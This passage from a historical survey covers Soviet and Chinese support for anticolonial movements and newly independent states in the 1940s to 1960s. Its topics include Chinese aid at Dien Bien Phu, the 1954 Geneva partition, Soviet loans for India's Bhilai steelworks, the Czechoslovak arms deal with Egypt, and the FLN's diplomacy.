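McVey explained the timing of the revolts by arguing that each country already had the makings of one, and that the two-camps doctrine at most contributed. Hack and Wade (2009) instead argue in *The origins of the Southeast Asian Cold War* that the doctrine set off the revolts, because several parties rebelled when they had good reason not to. India's nationalists had just won independence. The Malayan party was mostly Chinese, and much of the Malay majority distrusted it after racial clashes in 1945 and 1946. In December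 1947 the party had reaffirmed its policy of legal political and union work. Three months later its leaders decided to prepare for armed revolt, and justified this in the language of the two camps.

Moscow influenced the revolts of 1948, but it did not order them or supply arms for them, and it apparently did not expect them. Its doctrine countered the strongest objection inside the parties that rebelled, which was that conditions were not ripe. The Indonesian communists also sought Soviet and Dutch advice, which Muso brought home with him. Party leaders may still have used Moscow's language to justify decisions they had made for local reasons, and the Malayan communists were under heavy pressure from the British.

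### Why Stalin gave Ho Chi Minh so little

Ho Chi Minh had a much stronger claim to Stalin's support than Sukarno did. He had worked for the Comintern, and communists controlled the Viet Minh, the front that had taken power in Hanoi. Full-scale war with France began in December 1946, but Stalin did not recognize Ho's government until the end of January 1950 and sent it no weapons before then.

Until May 1947, the French Communists sat in the government that was fighting Ho Chi Minh, which was the first obstacle to Soviet support for him. That March, their ministers voted for its military budget while the party's other deputies abstained. Stalin also doubted Ho, who in 1945 had announced the dissolution of his own Communist Party to broaden his support and had written to President Truman for help. Even a willing Soviet government would have struggled to deliver anything, because Chinese Nationalists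 held the territory north of Vietnam.

The Chinese communists removed the last obstacle when they reached the Vietnamese border at the end of 1949. In *China and the French Indochina War*, Chen Jian (2024) uses Chinese party documents to describe what happened next. In January 1950 China became the first country to recognize Ho's government. Ho, already on his way to ask for help, reached the border a few days later after a seventeen-day walk. He went on to Beijing, where Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, recommended granting all his requests.

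Ho also wanted Soviet aid, so he travelled on to Moscow. Stalin received him coolly. Stalin was mainly concerned with Europe and unsure of Ho's intentions and abilities, and he referred the request for aid to the Chinese. This fitted his understanding with Liu, reached the previous summer, that China would take the larger part in promoting revolution in East Asia. Stalin could now support the Vietnamese war without paying for most of it or confronting France himself.

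Mao accepted the task willingly. He and his colleagues believed they had a duty to spread a revolution modelled on their own, but they also feared a Western attack on China through Korea, Taiwan or Indochina. Defeated Nationalist troops were already sheltering along the Vietnamese border. Liu told the advisers leaving for Vietnam that China would be in difficulty if the enemy stayed there.

### Chinese weapons, training and advisers

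China sent 79 experienced officers to Vietnam in August 1950 under General Wei Guoqing. Mao gave them two jobs, to help build a regular army and to help plan its major operations. They worked at army headquarters and with divisions, regiments and battalions. Vietnamese units also crossed into the Chinese province of Yunnan to train. The Chinese histories that Chen Jian uses give these figures for two bursts of supply:

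| Supplies | April to September 1950 | Siege of Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms | Over 14,000 guns and 1,700 machine guns | 3,000 guns of various types |
| Artillery | About 150 pieces | Over 100 pieces |
| Ammunition | Large amounts, no total given | About 2.4 million bullets and over 60,000 shells |
| Transport | No figure given | Over 200 trucks and 10,000 barrels of oil |
| Grain | 2,800 tons | About 1,700 tons |

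The first shipments equipped a campaign to clear the French from the frontier. General Chen Geng, one of China's best commanders, came to help direct it and advised the Vietnamese to surround the border town of Cao Bang, pick off the small posts around it and ambush the French relief columns. By mid-October the Viet Minh had destroyed seven French battalions, nearly 3,000 men by the Chinese count, and France had abandoned its line along the border. The Viet Minh could then bring supplies in and send recruits out for training with little interference on the ground.

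Chinese advice was not always good. The advisers endorsed an offensive in the Red River Delta, the rice-growing plain around Hanoi, where French artillery inflicted heavy losses on the Vietnamese in the first half of 1951. They then recommended fighting in the mountains of the northwest, where French troops would be far from their bases. Mao's government refused to send troops across the border when the Vietnamese asked for Chinese "volunteers" in 1952, though it had a large army of such "volunteers" in Korea at the time.

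In August 1953 the Vietnamese leadership decided to return to the delta, at the urging of its commander, Vo Nguyen Giap. Beijing objected in two telegrams within three days. Ho sided with the Chinese, and after much debate the Politburo went back to the northwestern plan. A Vietnamese division entered the delta anyway that autumn and lost more than 1,000 men. In November other divisions marched northwest, and the French commander, Henri Navarre, dropped paratroopers into the valley of Dien Bien Phu to stop them.

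### Who won Dien Bien Phu?

Navarre expected to supply a fortified camp by air and destroy any force that attacked it. The French had beaten Giap this way at Na San a year earlier. This time Giap surrounded the camp with about 51,000 regular troops and hid artillery and anti-aircraft guns in the hills. The first assault came on 13 March 1954, and within four days his guns had made the airstrip largely unusable. The garrison, which grew from 12,000 to 16,000 men, surrendered on 7 May.

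Chinese and Vietnamese accounts differ on who deserves credit for Điện Biên Phủ. In the Chinese version, Wei Guoqing proposed the encirclement, and Beijing guided the siege with instructions on trenches, snipers and concentrating artillery fire. *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ* (Goscha 2024), which draws largely on Vietnamese and French sources, gives Giap the central role. In this account, he sent scouts and diverted divisions to the valley as soon as the French landed.

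Chinese and Vietnamese accounts disagree most sharply about January 1954, when Giap called off a quick mass assault that the Vietnamese and their Chinese advisers had planned. Some of his guns were late and the French defences had grown stronger, so the attack would probably have been a disaster. Giap wrote in his memoirs that he made the decision himself and then persuaded Wei. Chinese historians point to a telegram Beijing sent two days earlier, which advised the army to split up the garrison and destroy it bit by bit. The two accounts are compatible, since Beijing could have recommended a different method of attack without telling Giap to postpone. Both sides had a motive to exaggerate. China and Vietnam fought each other in 1979, and relations were still hostile in 1990, when one of Chen Jian's main sources, an official history of the Chinese advisers, was published.

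China's material contribution is easier to judge. Artillery caused about 75 per cent of French losses, and the Viet Minh depended on China for heavy guns and shells. Late in the siege, Beijing told its advisers not to economize on shells because it would send enough. It also sent back four Vietnamese anti-aircraft battalions that were training in China, and two more battalions arrived with recoilless guns and rocket launchers just before the final assault. When French defences stopped the attack in early April, Chinese engineers came from Korea to teach the Viet Minh how to dig trenches and tunnels. *Lost in Translation* (Haun and Jackson 2025) argues that histories of the battle have neglected such transfers from the Korean War, and that the Americans were trying to pass on their own methods from that war to the French.

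But the Vietnamese carried most of the supplies and provided most of the food. Goscha counts 261,453 porters, at least half of them women, and 21,000 cargo bicycles. The army's supply office gathered 25,000 tons of rice, some of it by force from peasants in areas already going hungry, while Yunnan province supplied 1,870 tons. Goscha puts Vietnamese deaths in the whole campaign at about 25,000, including civilians. To take the camp, the Viet Minh needed both Chinese guns and a government able to mobilize a quarter of a million people to move supplies through the mountains under bombing.

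### The patrons press for partition

The conference that would settle the war opened in Geneva during the siege. China and the Soviet Union both wanted a settlement. Stalin had died in March 1953, and his successors sought better relations with the West. According to Thomas (2024), in *The Geneva Conference of 1954*, they also hoped that a grateful France would reject a planned West European army that would include German troops. China had just fought the United States in Korea and did not want another war with it on its southern border. It also wanted to rebuild its economy and gain acceptance as a great power.

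China began gently pressing the Viet Minh to negotiate months before the 1954 Geneva Conference. In a telegram of 23 November 1953, quoted in *Neutralizing Indochina* (2017), Mao urged Ho to take diplomatic action. Within a week, a Swedish newspaper published Ho's offer to negotiate. In March 1954 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, raised the idea of a dividing line in a telegram to Ho. He told Ho that a fixed line would give the Viet Minh a connected territory to govern. Ho's government agreed in principle to a dividing line before the conference.

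After the victory at Dien Bien Phu, the Viet Minh's chief delegate, Pham Van Dong, now wanted control of most of Vietnam and a place for allied movements in Laos and Cambodia, where the Viet Minh had troops that he would not acknowledge. On 15 June 1954 Zhou and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Dong that this would wreck the talks, and he agreed to withdraw from both countries. But on 19 June Zhou complained in a telegram to Mao that the Vietnamese leadership was still unwilling to make concessions in either country.

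Zhou met Ho and Giap in the Chinese city of Liuzhou in early July. Giap reported that the French side still had about 470,000 troops against his 300,000, and that conquering all of Indochina would probably take three to five years. Zhou warned that the Americans would intervene if the communists asked for too much. Ho agreed to seek peace and wanted the dividing line at the 16th parallel. In Moscow, Zhou found that Soviet leaders also wanted terms the French government could accept, as his telegram of 11 July 1954 records. Back in Geneva, he spent a night persuading Dong, whom he suspected of stalling, and promised that all of Vietnam would be theirs once the French had gone.

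The final bargaining was over where to divide Vietnam. On 14 July Zhou reported to Mao (1954) that the French were demanding the 18th parallel but would settle for a line between there and the 16th. Zhou, with Molotov's approval, accepted the 17th. This gave the south the roughly 110 kilometres of coast between the 16th and 17th parallels, including the cities of Hue and Da Nang.

In *The Democratic Republic of Vietnam and the 1954 Geneva Conference*, Asselin (2011) disputes many historians' view that the Viet Minh's patrons betrayed it at Geneva. He objects that most of these historians did not use Vietnamese sources and could not point to any specific threat from Moscow or Beijing. Party documents from Hanoi show that the leaders had their own reasons to stop fighting. Their army was exhausted, they feared American intervention, and they grew more alarmed in June when Ngo Dinh Diem, an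 anticommunist with American connections, was appointed premier in Saigon. They also held out successfully on some points. Zhou seemed ready to let the French keep part of Hanoi and its port, Haiphong, but Ho insisted on both cities and got them. His delegation also secured a deadline for national elections, an issue on which both patrons had been silent until mid-July.

Asselin makes a good case that Vietnamese leaders accepted partition by their own judgement, but the case is weaker for the particular terms. Dong gave way on Laos and Cambodia at a meeting where his Soviet and Chinese patrons confronted him together, before Diem's appointment could have influenced him. Asselin also cites a Vietnamese foreign ministry scholar who reports that Dong later held the Chinese responsible for the 17th parallel. Vietnamese leaders knew that China supplied their shells, so Zhou did not need to threaten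 them.

The Geneva settlement required Viet Minh soldiers to leave areas in the centre and south that they had held for years, and some party members were angry. In the Mekong Delta, cadres asked Le Duan, the party's leader there, whether the Chinese and Soviets had forced the government to give so much away. Diem's government rejected the agreement, the elections due by July 1956 never took place, and by the end of the decade the Vietnamese were at war again.

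### Two wars compared

Indonesia shows that a colony could win a war of independence without communist arms if another country had power over the colonial ruler. The Netherlands needed American money, and Washington was willing to use this to put pressure on the Dutch once it trusted the Indonesian leadership. France needed American money too, but Washington backed the French because the Viet Minh was communist, and increased its help after China began to arm the Viet Minh. Chinese weapons helped the Viet Minh overcome American support for France, which its own politics and choice of patron had partly brought about.

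The border explains much of the difference in what the two movements could receive. Indonesia was a group of islands under a Dutch naval blockade. Its youth organizations planned to send 25 delegates to Calcutta, but only six arrived, mainly because of the blockade. Shipping rifles would have been at least as hard, even if Stalin had wanted to send them.

Vietnam before and after 1950 is a closer comparison than Vietnam and Indonesia, because the movement, its leader and its enemy stayed the same. For more than three years of war, Ho received no weapons from Stalin, who was his patron in theory but was thousands of kilometres away. Within nine months of walking to the Chinese border, Ho had modern arms for his main units and had driven the French from the frontier. But China armed the Viet Minh partly to keep Western armies away from its own territory, and by July 1954 a communist state in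 only the northern half of Vietnam was enough for that.

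## What did Khrushchev offer newly independent states, and what came of it?

Most countries that became independent in the ten years after the war were at peace by 1955, and they wanted steelworks, dams, engineers and steady buyers for their crops rather than the kind of help China gave the Viet Minh. Khrushchev offered all of these on easy terms, and he sold modern weapons to governments the West would not arm. India got a large steelworks, and Egypt got a modern arsenal. In West Africa the partnerships deteriorated within a few years, and after a series of coups Soviet officials decided they had paid too little attention to soldiers.

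### Why Khrushchev turned to Asia and Africa

Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence meant competing with the West without war. He had the most room to do so in the newly independent states, because many Asian and African governments had not yet taken sides, while the dividing line in Europe hardly moved. In December 1955 Anastas Mikoyan, who handled foreign trade for the Soviet leadership, urged doubtful colleagues to support aid. Hilger's *The Soviet Union and India* quotes him as saying that competing more seriously with the United States meant supporting several countries.

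Moscow also had a defensive motive. Delegates from 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955, and some condemned Soviet rule in Eastern Europe as another form of colonialism. Hilger argues that Moscow courted India, the most prominent neutral country, partly to stop the new states from siding against the Soviet Union.

Khrushchev also believed in the anticolonial cause. Telepneva links his interest in the colonies to his peasant childhood and to his campaign to revive socialism at home after Stalin. His son Sergei recalled that Khrushchev saw "the almost forgotten dream of revolution" reborn in the colonies.

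Khrushchev's strongest appeal to newly independent states was the Soviet Union's own economic record. In *The Soviet Union as a Development Actor in West Africa*, an interview with Hošman (2023), the historian Alessandro Iandolo says that the Soviet Union could not match American military power or popular culture, but could present itself as a poor farming country that had industrialized quickly. Soviet officials left out the famine and forced labour that had accompanied this growth.

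### The tour of 1955

Khrushchev and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, landed in New Delhi on 18 November 1955. Nearly a million people lined the twelve-mile route from the airport, according to a newsreel cameraman's notes, *India Welcomes Marshal Bulganin and Khrushchev* (1955). The two men spent a month in India, Burma and Afghanistan, making speeches against colonialism and offering trade.

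The Central Committee of the CPSU summed up the results of the trip for the East German leadership in a confidential report, *Information on Khrushchev and Bulganin's November-December 1955 trip to India, Burma* (1956). In India, Khrushchev publicly backed the government's claims to Kashmir, which Pakistan disputed, and to Goa, which Portugal still ruled. He also agreed to supply a million tons of iron sheet. The Afghans asked for enough weapons to equip six or seven divisions, a tank brigade and an air brigade, and Khrushchev and Bulganin agreed in principle.

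Burma had a large rice surplus that it could not sell. The Soviet leaders offered to buy all of its export rice in return for Soviet goods of equal value. They also promised Rangoon a technological institute as a gift. Burma's prime minister, U Nu, responded with a gift of rice worth as much as the building, and the report acknowledged that this amounted to an exchange.

Nehru asked his Soviet guests where India's communists got the money for their large operations, and complained that four of them had travelled secretly to Moscow in 1951. The guests replied that they had never hidden their sympathy for foreign communists. Before U Nu could raise the subject of the armed communist revolt in Burma, the visitors promised not to interfere.

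The tour worried Washington. The CIA's *Bulganin-Khrushchev Tour of South Asia*, a briefing from just before the Burmese visit, noted that Burma was already grateful for rice purchases and impressed by aid that seemed to come without conditions. Later that December, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Burma* asked what assistance the United States could offer to keep the country from becoming more involved with the communist states, so Burma could now expect better offers from both sides.

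But barter soon caused trouble. In 1956 Burma received more cement from the Soviet bloc than it could store or use, and some of it spoiled in the monsoon. Cash would have let the Burmese buy what they needed when they needed it.

### How a Soviet loan worked

Soviet economic aid usually came as loans at about 2.5 per cent annual interest, and seldom as grants. Borrowers typically spent the money on Soviet machinery and specialists and repaid it over about twelve years, often in local goods. This suited countries that were short of dollars, as well as the Soviet Union, which was also short of them.

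The steelworks at Bhilai in central India is an example of the method. In February 1955, nine months before the tour, India and the Soviet Union signed an agreement for a plant that would make a million tons of steel a year. The Soviet Union provided a credit of about 650 million rupees, or $136 million. According to a government answer to the upper house of India's parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1956), India would repay whatever it drew in any year in twelve equal annual instalments, starting by 15 March of the following year. The same terms applied to a later credit of 500 million roubles.

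Assuming for simplicity that India drew the whole 650 million rupees in one year, it would have repaid about 54 million of the principal each year. Interest on the remaining debt would have started at about 16 million rupees and fallen to little more than 1 million in the last year. Total interest would have been about 106 million rupees, or 16 per cent of the loan. At the 4.75 per cent that the World Bank charged on a loan to an Indian steel company in 1952, interest on the same schedule would have been about 200 million.

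The table compares the Bhilai credit with that loan, using the figures in the Rajya Sabha's *World Bank Loan for Steel Plant* (1953).

| | Soviet credit for Bhilai | World Bank steel loan |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | The Indian state | A private company, with a state guarantee |
| Interest | 2.5 per cent | 4.75 per cent |
| First repayment | The year after each drawing | April 1959, over six years after the loan |
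| Means of repayment | Rupees, which Moscow could spend on Indian goods | Foreign currency |
| Use | Soviet equipment and services | Equipment from many countries |

The Soviet loan was cheaper and easier to repay, but India had to start repaying it sooner and could not choose among equipment suppliers. In December 1958 the government told the Rajya Sabha (1958) that Bhilai would cost 1,640 million rupees without its township, so the Soviet credit covered about 40 per cent. West German and British firms were building similar plants at Rourkela and Durgapur, which were estimated to cost 2,000 million and 1,530 million rupees. The Soviet plant was therefore not unusually cheap to build, and India had avoided depending on any one supplier.

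WordDisk's online encyclopedia entry *Bhilai Steel Plant* reports that 1,162 Soviet personnel had been brought to the project by November 1959. Indian engineers and technicians also trained in the Soviet Union, and a minister told the Parliament of India (1958) that Moscow had agreed to add the cost of the training to the credit, which also covered machines.

Both governments were pleased with Bhilai, but its political results disappointed Moscow. Hilger compares it with Magnitogorsk, the steel city that Stalin built in the 1930s as a model of socialism. Soviet planners hoped that heavy industry would push India toward socialism, but Stalin had also relied on a one-party state and a great deal of force. India kept its elections, its private companies and its own economic planners, who ignored Soviet advice on land reform.

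Ordinary trade went less well than the showpiece. Hilger finds that Soviet exports often arrived late or in poor condition, and that in 1961 the trade ministry suspended exports of some machinery because of its poor quality. A few years later the Soviet Union lost part of the Indian market for farm machinery to Czechoslovakia.

Moscow also offered scholarships, and in 1960 it opened the People's Friendship University for students from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Soviet Union educated many doctors and engineers who could not have afforded to study in the West, but some students met with racism. In December 1963 several hundred Africans marched to Red Square after the death of a Ghanaian student outside Moscow. They believed he had been murdered for courting a Russian woman, but Soviet officials said he had frozen to death while drunk.

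### How the aid compared with the West's

India received much more aid from the West than from the Soviet Union. Foreign aid for its second five-year plan (1956 to 1961) came to nearly 9,000 million rupees, according to the newspaper report *West's Aid To India In Critical Year*. Western countries provided about two-thirds of this, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia about two-ninths, and the World Bank the rest. The United States alone gave twice as much as the two communist countries combined.

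American officials estimated that the Soviet Union promised non-communist developing countries roughly $4 billion in economic aid between 1954 and 1964 but delivered less than half of it. Western governments gave more than $4 billion in 1960 alone.

Soviet aid drew attention out of proportion to its size, partly because it went to a few visible projects, while much American aid to India came as surplus grain. The Soviet Union was also willing to finance state-owned heavy industry, which many American politicians disliked on principle. India first asked the United States to fund a steelworks at Bokaro, but withdrew the request in 1963 when it met opposition in Congress. The Soviet Union then lent 190 million roubles for the plant, again at 2.5 per cent over twelve years. By then India could bargain for more, and under the terms reported to the Parliament of India (1965), Indian organizations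 were to take the largest possible part in designing and supplying the plant.

### Arms for Egypt

Nasser wanted modern weapons to satisfy his officers and to defend Egypt against Israel, whose troops had raided Egyptian positions in Gaza in February 1955. But the United States, Britain and France supplied almost all the arms in the Middle East. In 1950 they had agreed to limit sales to Israel and the Arab states, which gave them influence over both sides' policies. The United States wanted Egypt to join a public alliance, which Nasser thought Egyptians would not accept, and it expected payment in dollars.

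Egyptian officials had sounded out Moscow since early 1954, and in April 1955 the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss an arms sale. It used Czechoslovakia as the seller, which made the deal look more like ordinary commerce. Moscow controlled the decision, though Telepneva credits Prague with the initiative and the Czechoslovaks certainly wanted the business. The Czechoslovak trade official who negotiated in Cairo that summer did not know that the Soviet ambassador, Daniil Solod, was already discussing arms with Nasser.

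The two sides signed the agreement in Prague on 12 September 1955, and Nasser announced it two weeks later. Egypt bought MiG-15 fighters, Ilyushin bombers, tanks, self-propelled guns and torpedo boats, and it could pay mostly in cotton over twelve years. Telepneva puts the price at $45.7 million, the Center for Israel Education's *Nasser and Naguib* puts it at more than $83 million, and some Western estimates were over $200 million. By October 1956 Egypt had received more than 500 tracked armoured vehicles, including about 200 tanks.

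In *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, Laron uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army had serious difficulty absorbing the weapons. Crews had to learn new equipment, and Egypt could not yet maintain the tanks and jets. Israel defeated Egyptian forces in Sinai in October 1956, about a year after the first deliveries.

The deal had a quicker political effect. The three Western powers could no longer keep arms from an Arab government by refusing to sell, because it could buy them from Moscow or Prague. In January 1956 Nasser arranged for Egypt to buy Czechoslovak weapons and pass them on to Syria. Arab leaders now had a reason to stay on good terms with him, and he had a stronger position in dealing with the West.

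The deal also brought risks. In July 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help pay for a dam on the Nile at Aswan, partly because of Nasser's dealings with the communist states. A week later he nationalized the Suez Canal Company, and that autumn Israel, Britain and France attacked. Moscow threatened to intervene, but American financial and diplomatic pressure did much more to make Britain and France pull out. Khrushchev still gained credit across the Arab world. In 1958 he agreed to lend Egypt money for the dam, on terms like Bhilai's, and the Egyptians completed it in 1970 with Soviet engineers.

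### The Congo in 1960

The Belgian Congo became independent on 30 June 1960. Its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, had almost no trained officials and an army commanded by Belgians. The soldiers mutinied within a week. Belgium sent in paratroopers without his consent, and the mining province of Katanga declared independence with Belgian support. Lumumba appealed first to the UN and the United States. The UN sent troops, but they would not put down the secession, so he asked Moscow for help.

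The Soviet Union sent transport planes, trucks and a small number of technicians. Lumumba used them to move soldiers towards the breakaway provinces in late August, and his soldiers killed many civilians on the way. Soviet help gave his opponents an argument for removing him but was far too small to protect him. American aircraft had carried many of the UN troops to the Congo. UN officials controlled the main airports and closed them when President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba on 5 September. Nine days later the army's chief of staff, Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, seized power with American backing. He gave the Soviet and Czechoslovak diplomats 48 hours to leave.

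Khrushchev heard of the coup while sailing to New York to address the UN General Assembly. Telepneva writes that Khrushchev spent the rest of the voyage working on a plan to replace the UN secretary-general, whom he accused of helping the West, with a committee of three. Most Asian and African governments avoided endorsing the plan. His other proposal, a declaration calling for an immediate end to colonialism, led the Assembly to adopt a milder text from Asian and African states that December.

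Lumumba's enemies captured him in December, and Katangese soldiers under Belgian officers shot him on 17 January 1961. His deputy, Antoine Gizenga, held out in the eastern city of Stanleyville. The Soviet government sent Gizenga money and encouraged its allies to supply him, but the city was far from the sea and Sudan would not let arms cross its territory. Moscow would not risk a clash with the West by forcing a way through.

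Khrushchev had hinted that Soviet troops might intervene, but Iandolo, in *Imbalance of power*, concludes that the Soviet Union lacked the military means to keep Lumumba's government in power. It had no bases nearby, few long-range transport planes and no fleet able to protect a supply route to Central Africa. The missiles with which it could destroy American cities were no help in supplying a friendly army there. According to Telepneva, the failure in the Congo led Moscow to rely more on secret help to its African allies.

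### Guinea, Ghana and Mali

West Africa seemed a better place for Soviet economic aid. Guinea, Ghana and Mali had small economies, so even a modest loan could make a difference, and their presidents wanted the state to lead development. Iandolo told Hošman that Soviet advisers did not try to set up communist governments there or force farmers into collectives. In practice, the non-capitalist path meant state farms, roads and light industry alongside private business. The advisers hoped success would attract other countries.

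#### Guinea

Guineans voted in September 1958 to leave the French empire at once. France cut off aid and withdrew its officials, and the United States was slow to recognize the new state. President Sékou Touré turned to the communist countries, and in 1959 the Soviet Union lent him $35 million. The Soviets undertook projects including a stadium, a technical college and a cannery, and lengthened the runway at Conakry's airport.

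Soviet equipment often arrived late or did not suit the climate, and Guinea lacked the technicians to run it. Touré also worried that the teachers and students who criticized him had friends in the Soviet embassy. In late 1961, after a teachers' protest over pay and strikes by students, he accused communist states of plotting with them. In December he expelled the Soviet ambassador, Daniil Solod, who had negotiated with Nasser. No convincing evidence of a Soviet plot has emerged. Touré may have believed in one, but the charge also helped him discredit his critics and signal to Washington that he was open to offers.

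Mikoyan flew to Conakry in January 1962 to repair relations. American aid increased, and Touré kept taking Soviet aid. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, he refused to let Soviet planes bound for Cuba refuel at the airport that Soviet engineers had improved. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they prepared a report, quoted by Telepneva, in which they complained that Touré had enjoyed Soviet aid and given little in return.

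#### Ghana

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, moved towards Moscow more slowly. British officials still held important posts, including command of the army and the chairmanship of the central bank. Nkrumah wanted to industrialize, and from 1960 the Soviet Union lent him money for state farms, a fishing fleet and factories. His largest project, a dam on the Volta River, depended on American, British and World Bank loans, so Ghana never relied on the Soviet Union alone.

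Ghana planned to use cocoa, its main export, to repay much of what it owed. The cocoa trade had grown up around British buyers, who Iandolo says had the means and motive to obstruct sales to others. British imperial historians dispute his view that the state cocoa board served buyers at least as well as farmers. Barter was also difficult to manage, since officials had to agree on prices and match shipments of goods that arrived at different times. The world cocoa price then fell sharply in the mid-1960s, leaving Ghana short of money for all kinds of imports.

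On 24 February 1966, while Nkrumah was on his way to Hanoi, the army and police overthrew him. The new rulers sent home hundreds of Soviet specialists and abandoned several unfinished projects. Iandolo thinks it reasonable to assume that Western governments knew of the coup beforehand and gave it some support. American records confirm that officials in Washington knew of plotting against Nkrumah a year before it, but Ghanaian officers had grievances of their own. Many resented Nkrumah for expanding the presidential guard with Soviet help and favouring it over the regular army.

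#### Mali

Mali, which became independent in 1960 under Modibo Keïta, was the poorest of the three. The Soviet Union sent geologists and agronomists, and Mali paid for the agronomists in peanuts. Peanuts sold for much less than cocoa, and because Mali is landlocked, they were expensive to move to a port. Iandolo does not think the Soviet economy gained from any of these exchanges. Moscow accepted them to loosen the former colonies' economic ties to Western Europe. Mali's economy did not grow as either side had hoped, and officers overthrew Keïta in November 1968.

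#### Why the partnerships disappointed both sides

The three countries had different politics and exports, but their projects had similar problems. Construction on most of them took longer and cost more than planned, and each side blamed the other for the extra expense. Iandolo also describes Soviet officials as often patronizing and sometimes racist towards their African partners. Western aid projects had many of the same faults, but Western governments had more money to cover the overruns. By the later 1960s Soviet growth had slowed, and the Soviet example that had attracted Nkrumah and Keïta was less persuasive.

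### From engineers to officers

The coups frightened Soviet leaders more than the unfinished factories did. Between 1963 and 1968, friendly or potentially friendly leaders lost power in Congo-Brazzaville, Algeria, Ghana and Mali, in most cases to soldiers. A few hundred troops could remove a president in a morning, while the factory he had signed a Soviet loan to build could still be years from opening.

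On 18 March 1966, three weeks after Nkrumah's fall, the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastnyi, told Bulgarian colleagues that the security services had underestimated secret work in African armies. In April a deputy foreign minister, Iakov Malik, told Czechoslovak officials that Moscow would no longer support the "megalomania" of African leaders. He wanted socialist countries to follow events in armies and police forces more closely and to expand military cooperation. Telepneva, who found these conversations in the archives, uses them to argue that Moscow moved its effort into arms, training and intelligence work after Khrushchev, rather than losing interest in Africa, as the older view held.

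Some allies saw a more basic problem. In June 1966 the head of Poland's solidarity committee, which handled contacts with African movements, doubted that African countries would ever join the socialist camp, since they could benefit from both sides. Czechoslovakia, short of foreign currency, began trying to make a profit on its arms exports. In a 1968 draft memo, which Hilger quotes, Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that the Soviet Union gave everyone a little and so could not compete. He suggested choosing a few important countries and making them attractive examples.

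Economics also favoured the change. Soviet tractors compared poorly with Western ones, but Soviet rifles, tanks and aircraft were sturdy, relatively cheap and available in large numbers. An army with Soviet tanks would keep needing Soviet parts, whereas a factory might eventually run without Soviet help. Training also brought Soviet instructors into regular contact with young officers who might one day govern.

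Events soon gave this reasoning mixed support. The officers who overthrew Keïta kept Mali's military ties with Moscow, which suggests that such ties could outlast the politician who had ordered the arms. But Indonesia had received about a billion dollars' worth of Soviet weapons by 1965, and its army then destroyed the largest communist party outside the communist states, killing hundreds of thousands of people. Egypt, the most heavily armed of Moscow's Arab partners, sent most of its Soviet military advisers home in 1972. Supplying an army gave Moscow access to its officers and some power to ration their equipment, but no control over their politics.

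The movements fighting Portugal had asked for weapons and instructors from the start, so the new policy suited them better than it had suited Nkrumah. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union opened a large training centre at Perevalnoe in Crimea, mainly for African fighters.

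## How did Algeria's nationalists use the rivalry of the great powers?

Algerian nationalists asked the communist states for arms years before the Soviet Union opened its training centre in Crimea, but they got little from Moscow for most of their war against France. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began the war on 1 November 1954, and Algeria became independent in July 1962. By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the FLN's units inside the country. But FLN leaders had learned that seeking help from China and the Soviet Union could alarm the Western powers, which might then press France to negotiate.

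France had treated Algeria as part of its own territory since 1848, and about a million people of European descent lived there among some nine million Muslims. French governments therefore called the war an internal matter. The FLN wanted to make it an international one, because its leaders doubted that they could beat France by force alone and remembered that outside powers had helped to settle the war in Indochina. In September 1958 they formed a government in exile, the Provisional Government of the Algerian Republic (GPRA, from its French initials). It worked from Cairo and later Tunis, and Tunisia and Morocco hosted its troops.

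### Why Moscow held back

Khrushchev called the Algerian war sacred in January 1961, but until 1960 he had put good relations with France first. Soviet leaders considered France the weakest member of the Western alliance. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, resented American leadership of NATO, and Soviet leaders hoped to widen the rift between France and the United States. They also feared that American influence would replace French rule in Algeria. According to Connelly's *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002), Khrushchev told de Gaulle he hoped the French would stay in some form, since otherwise the Americans would move in.

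Soviet officials also used Algeria to bargain over Germany. In August 1959 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, warned his French counterpart that Moscow might drop its "restraint" on Algeria if France kept supporting West Germany. The threat was useful only while Moscow was still holding back some aid from the Algerian nationalists.

The French Communist Party gave the FLN little help in changing Soviet minds. A week after the war began, the party acknowledged that Algeria had a national problem but refused to approve the armed struggle. In March 1956 it supported the special powers that Prime Minister Guy Mollet wanted to fight the rebellion. Its leader, Maurice Thorez, had described Algeria since 1939 as a nation still forming out of several peoples, including the European settlers. The FLN held that an Algerian nation already existed and that France had conquered it.

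In *Report attached to 'Development of Relations with Socialist Countries'* (1961), apparently written a year or more before its archival date, GPRA officials concluded that Moscow recognized no Algerian problem, only "an Algerian aspect to the struggle against imperialism". They also blamed their own side. The FLN had occasionally threatened to turn to the communist states, but only as "verbal blackmail" to get better terms from the West, and this had given Moscow little reason to trust the movement.

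The FLN and the communists distrusted each other. *The Algerian Revolution and the Communist Bloc* (Asselin, 2015) describes FLN leaders as nationalists who regarded Algeria's own communists as counter-revolutionaries but were willing to use the communist states for their own ends.

### Recognition and arms

The first Soviet weapons came through Egypt and Syria, which asked Moscow for arms on Algeria's behalf between 1956 and 1958 and passed them on, so the Soviet Union did not have to deal openly with the FLN. Shipments by sea risked seizure by the French navy, which stopped a Yugoslav ship, the *Slovenija*, off Oran in January 1958 and took about 150 tons of arms. In April 1959 it seized more than 500 tons from a Czechoslovak ship, the *Lidice*.

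China acted more openly. It recognized the GPRA on 22 September 1958, three days after the leaders proclaimed it. North Korea and North Vietnam followed that week, according to a list by the GPRA (1959) that includes neither the Soviet Union nor any East European state. France had warned that Soviet recognition of the GPRA would end normal diplomatic relations. China had no relations with France to lose, and no seat at the United Nations. In *Annex #1 to 'Summary of Meeting between Ambassador to Arab States Kiesewetter'* (1961), Algerian officials connected China's firm support for colonized peoples with its own exclusion, and advised their colleagues to watch how the West treated China.

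An Algerian delegation visited Beijing in December 1958, and the Chinese government held a nationwide "Algeria Day" in its honour. The GPRA then began to accept Chinese military aid. Mao's only condition was that the Algerians fight on until total victory.

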